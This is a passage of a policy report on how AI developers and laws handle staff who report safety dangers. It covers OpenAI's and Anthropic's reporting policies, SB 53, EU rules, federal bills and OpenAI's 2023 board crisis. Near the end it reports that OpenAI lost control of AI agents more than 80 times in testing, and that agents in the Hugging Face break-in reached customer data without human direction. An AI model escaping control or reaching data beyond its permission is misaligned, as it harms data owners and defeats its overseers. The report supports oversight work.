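| Possible results | Discipline, better policies or processes | No further action, or escalation |
| Follow-up | In some cases, a check for retaliation 30–45 days after closure | Notice that the review has ended |

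The deadlines are targets, and OpenAI can make exceptions to the 30-day update. An investigator reports to an appropriate manager, who has to agree on the outcome and any discipline.

The invented case could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but its first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The policy has no rule for reports that fit both categories. Misconduct gets the stricter procedure, so the researcher would have a better chance of a formal investigation by writing that the launch team knowingly skipped a required test than by writing that the model may help attackers, even though the danger to the public matters more. Accusing the team also turns a technical dispute into a personal one, which may make colleagues defensive.

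The current rules are still an improvement for this researcher. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI (2024) referred concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so the launch team could have judged its own decision. The company gave feedback case by case and asked staff not to conduct their own investigations, which might have discouraged the researcher from trying the sixty rewordings. The 2026 version drops that request, but its main text omits a sentence from 2024 that forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. That ban would have been most useful in a small team, where anonymity protects people least.

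Staff can also take a concern to a regulator, Congress or another public authority without telling OpenAI first. However, the policy lists media leaks, other unauthorised disclosures and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Only its appendix on the European Union describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes public. A researcher in San Francisco who sends the transcripts to an outside expert without permission could therefore be investigated. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about whether the researchers' outside contacts broke company rules.

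### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with the help of lawyers and academics, and sent its findings to the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) then checked the new version against 13 recommendations and found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

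AIWI particularly welcomed OpenAI's decisions to give Compliance the central role, create a separate category for safety concerns, and set deadlines for communicating with people who file reports. The first change responds to a conflict of interest in the old system, in which reports went through the legal team. As Transformer pointed out, the same lawyers would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. The deadlines help safety researchers less than AIWI's summary suggests, because OpenAI lists them only under misconduct.

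AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives, human resources and the legal team, or whether the subject experts come from inside OpenAI. The company told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys developers about their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that Compliance can consult internal experts while withholding details of the case. Withholding details protects the reporter, but in a specialised field the best-informed colleague may be working on the launch.

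If Compliance misunderstands the transcripts, the researcher has no stated right under the policy to appeal for a second review or to put the case directly to the board's committee. By contrast, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can appeal after their panel process ends.

It is also unclear whether staff could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. Most American technology companies employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy doesn't normally create enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so. OpenAI's ban on retaliation may therefore add little to the legal protection staff already have.

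AIWI also found no commitment to report the channel's results to the board, staff or the public. *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies did publish statistics about whistleblowing cases. Such figures would help staff judge whether reporting is worth the risk.

Internal reporting seems to carry a risk of retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers at the SEC in 2021 had first reported internally, while people who first reported internally accounted for 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If the 75 percent held for all whistleblowers, those who started inside the company would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. This estimate is probably unreliable because the two figures describe different groups. Part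 of any difference would also arise because an employer can't punish someone for a tip it never hears about.

AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, and it called this assessment preliminary. It reviewed only the document, so OpenAI may in practice do some of the things AIWI found missing.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own framework

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Lawbreaking and other misconduct fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. The published policy is mainly for employees and board members, though outside research partners can apparently use it too. The reporting channel existed before Anthropic published the policy. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* had already described anonymous reports on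 the company's compliance, and readers had asked to see the policy.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its policy without pressure from a scandal or regulator. This praise may be too generous, since a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel was about to take effect, though the law did not require Anthropic to publish its policy.

Anthropic has revised its rules since then. The Future of Life Institute lists a version of the noncompliance policy dated 24 March 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the main commitments in a version that took effect on 8 July. A report would go through these steps:

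1. The researcher files a named or anonymous report. Staff can choose who receives it, and the choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer.
2. Anthropic promptly investigates and documents what it finds.
3. If the evidence supports the report, the company takes corrective action in proportion to the problem. If the breach also involves a material safety risk, the company promptly notifies the board and may inform the public.
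4. Every quarter, the board receives an update on reports of possible noncompliance, including those that the company could not substantiate.

The quarterly update is a strength because directors learn about rejected reports too, so they can ask why managers dismissed one or notice that several people have complained about the same team. OpenAI's policy includes no similar commitment to its board.

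Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken its framework, but also implements and interprets that framework and approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post in December 2025. This arrangement is a weakness because a researcher who thinks a release broke the framework might have to convince the person who approved that release. The researcher can report to another executive instead, but that executive would have to question a senior colleague's decision.

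Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, reports about the officer went to the company's president. The July 2026 framework requires at least one recipient to be a board member. This may change little, because the president in 2025, Daniela Amodei, was already a director. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Requiring a director with no management job would give the researcher a more independent reader.

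The framework also limits what counts as a breach. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks fall under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as one for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The danger in the researcher's twenty transcripts may therefore fall outside this channel. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns, but it has not published comparable procedures for them. The Future of Life Institute reads the policy more broadly, as protecting reports about poor risk management in general, so the company might accept the report anyway.

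A rewrite of the framework in February 2026 narrowed the grounds for complaint further. Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would keep its models' risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now presents many of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. A researcher can still complain about a missing risk report or a breach of procedure. But if Anthropic follows its procedures and releases a model the researcher considers too dangerous, there may be no noncompliance to report.

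Other commitments make breaches easier to notice. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can compare them with the public versions and object if the company has hidden something important. Until July, it promised to share them with all staff with regular security clearance. It also plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It promises that non-disparagement terms will not stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, although they still may not disclose confidential information.

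The Future of Life Institute found no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the person who made it what happened, and no right of appeal. The board may therefore learn more about the outcome than that person does.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and found no full public reporting policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. None has been found since.

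Google disputes this in a sense. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said that it had a public policy, citing its code of conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code tells employees and the extended workforce where to raise concerns and bans retaliation. It doesn't include the detailed procedures in the internal policies. Google's survey answers describe some generous protections, including for staff who responsibly go to the media when other routes fail, but outsiders can't check the answers against those policies.

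Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public can't access. The company also told the Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. The procedure would let staff report confidentially or anonymously, and all reports would go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer leads the company's AI work, so the plan has the same weakness as Anthropic's use of its Responsible Scaling Officer.

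xAI has said that its employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In its safety framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" as one way to discover a serious incident, alongside automatic monitoring and public comments on X. It doesn't explain how an employee should escalate a concern, who would receive it or what would protect the employee afterwards.

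When a company doesn't publish its reporting policy, a researcher considering a job there can't find out beforehand how it treats staff who raise concerns, and outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its own procedure. Its channels aren't necessarily worse than those of other companies, since it could treat its staff well under private rules.

### The case for internal review

Developers have serious reasons for wanting to handle safety disputes themselves. OpenAI calls resolving safety concerns a "high context endeavor", meaning that reviewers need to know a lot about the model, its tests and its other safeguards. The instructions in the twenty transcripts might fail in practice, or a filter the researcher didn't test might block them. A colleague would probably discover this sooner than an outsider.

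OpenAI also argues that people can disagree in good faith. It asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues acted with good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated the issue properly. This advice is reasonable when two experts weigh the same evidence differently, because it may be that neither did anything wrong, and a formal investigation could make people afraid to make difficult decisions.

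Secrecy is the third reason. In the statement accompanying its 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology affects national security. In the invented case, the transcripts could help attackers if the researcher posted them online. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because the laws might expose trade secrets, although Anthropic endorsed the California law in September 2025.

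These arguments justify expert and confidential review, but they don't require the people who made a decision to control its review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels combine expertise with some distance from the disputed decision. Anthropic already lets METR's staff see much confidential information. Good-faith disagreement is a reason not to punish anyone, but the researcher could still receive a written explanation.

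Panels would not take much labour either. Suppose a developer has 10,000 employees and one in a hundred escalates a safety concern each year. If three people spent two weeks on each of the 100 cases, the total would be 600 weeks of work, or about 12 full-time employees. Expert time is scarce at these companies, but this would be only about 0.1% of the workforce.

### The policies and the five-part test

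| | Does information arrive? | Is the receiver independent? | Must the company answer? | Is there a judgement? | Can consequences follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Yes, by several routes | Partly. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest | Yes, normally within 30 days | Yes, on whether someone broke a rule | Yes, if a manager agrees |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Yes, by several routes | Unclear | Only to say that the review has ended | On who should decide, but not necessarily on the decision | Only if leaders or directors act |
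| Anthropic, noncompliance | Yes, for breaches of one framework | Partly. Staff can avoid the officer but may still depend on an executive | To the board each quarter, with no stated deadline for the reporter | Yes, on whether the company broke its framework | Yes, through corrective action |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Channels exist, but their details are mostly private | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

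OpenAI's reporting policy covers a wider range of safety concerns than Anthropic's, but Anthropic makes a firmer promise to investigate the concerns its policy covers. A researcher with a vague but serious worry would probably do better under OpenAI's policy, while one who can point to a broken commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy would do better under Anthropic's.

Neither company's reporting procedure pauses a launch during the review. If OpenAI treated the skipped tests as misconduct, the researcher could receive an acknowledgement on the second business day and an update on day 30, three weeks after the model's release. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but doesn't define "promptly", and its next quarterly update to the board could come more than two months after the release. The report could stop the launch only if, within nine days, it reached an executive or director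 who had the power to delay the release and used it.

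## What the law protects and whom it obliges to act

Staff may have no way to enforce a company's promise not to punish them for reporting a danger. A law can let them sue, and can require someone outside the company to deal with their report. Most whistleblower laws mainly protect the person who reports. Few require anyone to act, and many don't protect AI staff who warn about something that isn't illegal.

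### Dangers that break no law

No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies in the United States. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, so railway workers and food packers have federal protections that AI researchers lack. AI staff mostly depend on state law, usually California's.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected violation of any local, state or federal law. The employee can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. But the section doesn't cover dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that, with a little prompting, gives extremely effective help to someone trying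 to make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a tester who warns the government.

The tester could also face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

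One reason to protect only reports of illegal conduct is that a court can judge a breach of a statute more easily than a disputed danger. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain their rivals' secrets by hiring people who know them. That risk is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to exclude reports of serious dangers that break no law, since officials can keep what they receive confidential.

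Some states already protect workers in every industry who report dangers. In Illinois, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's general law also covers dangers that break no law. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315, both of which cover the most capable AI models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, RAISE takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Each new duty gives staff another kind of violation to report, and workers who fear a danger that breaks no law can use the older general laws.

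### Reports that never leave the company

Some laws protect employees only if they have gone to the authorities. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

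An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect purely internal reports of securities fraud at listed companies. But the employee has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can't recover double back pay.

The ruling affects AI staff mainly when they think a developer has misled investors. This matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The ruling also gives worried employees an incentive to contact the SEC before telling a manager, because that is the safest course under Dodd-Frank, but doing so gives the company less chance to fix the problem first. Section 1102.5 avoids this incentive because it protects internal reports from the start.

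### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Stricter rules apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

It isn't always clear which companies those are. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Three days later, Kodama and Chen also named Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU rules govern. Outsiders often can't tell who is right, because developers don't always publish how much computing power they used.

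SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by creating new legal duties whose violation they can report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

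Section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports a breach of these rules. If a company's published framework requires a second round of tests and the launch team skips it, the team has now broken the law as well as the company's promise. The company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change.

For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a smaller group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition could include most people who work on safety or information security, since stolen model weights can lead to such an incident. It could also include only the few who assess catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer on a product team who notices a danger can't be sure of protection.

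The danger also has to be specific and substantial, and it has to result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
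- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under these limits, a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people might qualify, although the expected number of deaths is ten, while a near-certain accident that kills 40 people would not. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't qualify either, however large.

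Under SB 53, covered employees can take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone senior to them, or another covered employee with the power to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, and the law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. It would therefore have done little to help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if, as two of them say, the company objected to their dealings with outsiders.

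### The anonymous channel and the Attorney General

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing does not receive it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

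The quarterly report is probably the most useful of these rules, because it means managers can't lawfully keep a complaint from the whole board. The monthly update is also more than many internal policies promise. But a company can comply with both and still reject every concern, and directors don't have to judge the concerns themselves.

SB 53 doesn't define a "reasonable" channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company might put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive whom staff want to report. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only covered employees can use the channel, the company has fewer people to suspect.

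An employee whom the company identifies as the source of a report may have less protection than they expected. A covered employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but to win a retaliation claim they need reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. A researcher with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them for it.

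Outside the company, whistleblower reports go mainly to the Attorney General, whose office runs a hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. The Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53, but has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from companies, but has no clear power to make them change anything. A researcher who tells the state about a danger that breaks no law therefore gains some protection from retaliation, but no right to an investigation or a decision.

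The number of reports the Attorney General has received does not appear to be public yet. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but those cover incidents that have already happened.

Companies have little to fear from California's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a greater threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company, which holds most of the evidence, has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can also be awarded attorney's fees.

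### What the late amendments removed

Critics think SB 53 looks stronger than it is. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm.

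Defenders can reply that the definition of a covered employee matters less than it seems, because section 1102.5 already protects every employee who reports a violation of law. Because SB 53 made a company's published framework legally binding, many of the most likely complaints are now reports of violations. At least one revision also broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which an earlier draft had set at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

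The reply works for a permanent employee who knows that the company skipped a required test. It doesn't help employees outside the covered group who see a danger that breaks no law, or contractors, whom section 1102.5 also leaves out. Leaving out contractors is a serious omission because developers often use them to attack a model and find its weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to discover a danger have the least protection if they report it.

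### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 does more to make those who receive reports respond to them. Companies and national authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, although authorities can take six months in some cases. The directive also protects contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives could matter a great deal in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Institute for Law & AI notes that both partners in a couple often work in AI.

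The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Kodama and Chen wrote that enforceable protection for employees whose contracts fall under EU law would start in August 2026. Few of the people who train the most capable models have such contracts. Most work in California, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU.

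Like section 1102.5, the directive requires a breach, but it defines "breach" more broadly. An act that defeats the purpose of EU rules can count as a breach even if it doesn't strictly violate them. Running a required safety test so badly that the results are meaningless might qualify.

Insiders can also report to the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models and has an online tool for whistleblowers. The directive sets deadlines for national authorities to reply, but the office is part of the European Commission. Someone who uses the tool may therefore reach the best-informed regulator without having the same right to a reply.

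Many developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined to. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise applies even if no law was broken. But the companies made it to regulators, so a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't sue a company for breaking it.

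### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors when they report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

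Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe, and that it suits uncertain AI risks better than SB 53's threshold. A danger to 40 people could qualify under the federal standard, but a court might not consider a forecast of a one-in-four chance of harm specific enough.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employer, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Because reports to the employer count, the bill would cover someone in Somers's position who had told only a manager. Companies couldn't force these disputes into private arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward, although the fraud cases in healthcare suggest that rewards can increase reporting.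 It also doesn't oblige anyone in government to investigate the danger, so a member of Congress could leave the researcher's letter unread.

Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

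Congress could also pass similar protections through other bills. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. A draft House bill from the same month, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. The draft would also, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

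The lawmakers who wrote the draft later split it into several bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a committee hearing in September. That bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to one of the lawmakers' offices, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress replaced SB 53 without matching its whistleblower rules, covered employees could lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because the draft preserves general state laws, and it would then protect reports that a company had broken the new federal rules.

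### A weak test under three sets of rules

The hypothetical researcher's case would be fairly easy in California if the launch team had skipped a test that the company's published framework requires. It would be harder if the team had run the second round but given two testers one afternoon to try ten rewordings, and they had found nothing. The researcher would still have about twenty worrying transcripts and nine days before the launch, but nobody would clearly have broken a law, because the framework requires "two rounds of testing" without specifying how thorough they must be.

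In California, the researcher's protection depends on what the instructions are for. If they would help a person attack a computer network, SB 53 does not cover the danger, because it includes only cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight. The researcher would then have to argue that a test this weak violates the framework, or that the company misled the public by describing it as adequate. If the instructions were for a biological weapon, SB 53 could protect the researcher, provided they were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 victims.

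In the EU, the same researcher would have a better argument about the hacking instructions, since the Code of Practice covers help with cyberattacks. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. One afternoon falls so far short that the researcher might reasonably believe the company had breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose. That isn't certain, because a company can comply with the act in other ways.

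The federal bill would probably provide the clearest protection. The researcher could describe the danger, show that managers knew about the twenty transcripts, and argue that they hadn't responded appropriately. Protection wouldn't depend on the kind of attack or the researcher's job title.

| | Does it protect a report about hacking instructions? | Does it protect a report about a biological weapon? | Must anyone respond? |
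|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, unless the weak test breaks the framework | Yes, for a covered employee with reasonable cause | The company, with monthly updates if the researcher uses its channel |
| EU, with an EU contract | Possibly, if the weak test amounts to a breach | Possibly, on the same condition | The company or a national authority, normally within three months |
| Proposed federal law | Probably | Probably | Nobody |

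None of these rules would automatically delay the launch. The first monthly update in California could arrive three weeks after the release, and the EU's feedback more than two months after it. An authority might intervene sooner if it thought the danger was serious enough, but the researcher couldn't force it to.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and had misled the public about its safety practices. The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking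 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No public sign indicates that a whistleblower prompted the suit. Hugging Face discovered the attack and told OpenAI, which disclosed it in July. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

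The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes "current and former employees" on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But the wording closely matches a public post by Paul Christiano, which Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reported. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who joined the board of the company's controlling foundation in September. The introduction also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state could have learned this from staff, from documents or from the published investigations of the break-in. A confidential source may exist, since the state would have good reason to conceal one.

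The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the complaint's title page, which doesn't list SB 53. The Attorney General can therefore act on a danger without relying on the AI law, which makes the lack of a clear mandate less of an obstacle than it first appears. But suing was his choice, and he sued four months after an attack that had made headlines around the world. A researcher who reports a danger before anything has happened can't count on the same response.

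SB 53 might not have protected an employee who had predicted the break-in exactly. The agents met the law's condition of acting without human direction, but they reached only five customer datasets, far below the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Insiders could still have helped the investigation. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with redacted messages, blog posts and little detail about the incidents. Someone at the company must have known about the 50 or more incidents it hadn't disclosed. If the state is right that OpenAI's public statements broke consumer law, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported them as misleading. But that employee would have had to think of the legal argument before the Attorney General made it, or find a lawyer who did.

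## Boards, trusts and safety committees with power over executives

California sued OpenAI only after the harm had happened, but a company's own board can act before a release. Unlike a hotline, directors can demand documents, question the people who wrote them, postpone a launch and dismiss the chief executive. If the researcher with twenty worrying transcripts convinces a compliance officer, the officer may still have to convince an executive, whereas a majority of the directors can stop the launch themselves.

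Directors usually have other jobs, meet only a few times a year, and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. A board can easily miss employees' objections, just as the officials who could have stopped the *Challenger* launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

### The legal duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law, which applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to make some effort to stay informed. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, thought the claim was weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors fail this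 duty if they set up no system at all, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

Shareholders rarely won lawsuits over poor board oversight until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had known about contamination problems for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer would be vulnerable to a similar lawsuit if they had no regular way to learn about tests for dangerous abilities.

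The duty is easy to satisfy, however. Directors who receive the test results, discuss them and approve the launch anyway have probably done what the law requires, even if the launch goes badly. Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking business risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the dangers of subprime mortgages, because deciding how much risk to take is part of running a bank. Releasing a dangerous but legal model might also count as a business risk. Under SB 53, though, a large developer that violates its own published framework now also violates California law.

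Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, normally after the harm has happened, and any money recovered goes to the company. The lawsuits can also take years. After Christopher Wylie's disclosures about Cambridge Analytica in 2018, Facebook shareholders sued over the board's oversight of privacy. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement on its second day.

### Five days at OpenAI

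The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2023 had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Three of its six members worked at the company: Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Concerns about Altman reached the outside directors informally. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that one director learned from an employee, in a hallway after a board meeting, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval. In autumn 2023 Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of repeatedly lying and of turning executives against each other. Sutskever later testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had sent it as a disappearing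 email because he feared a leak.

On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

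The participants still disagree about why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Toner told *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff the day after the dismissal that it came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices, finances or wrongdoing.

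The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its powers after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal. It found no sign that worries about product safety or the pace of development had caused the decision. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI, which Altman was leading again, never published the full report, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary.

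These accounts can be reconciled. The directors may have had no objection to any particular product but believed that they couldn't supervise the company's safety work if they couldn't trust what the chief executive told them. That would be a loss of trust, as WilmerHale found, but it would still matter for safety.

### When staff defeat the board

The old board did well on several parts of the five-part test. Information reached it, most of the directors who judged that information were independent of Altman, and they dismissed him, the most serious consequence available to them. Staff pressure then reversed the dismissal. Anyone who considers staff pressure a form of oversight has to explain why, in the largest example at any AI developer, it removed the people overseeing the chief executive.

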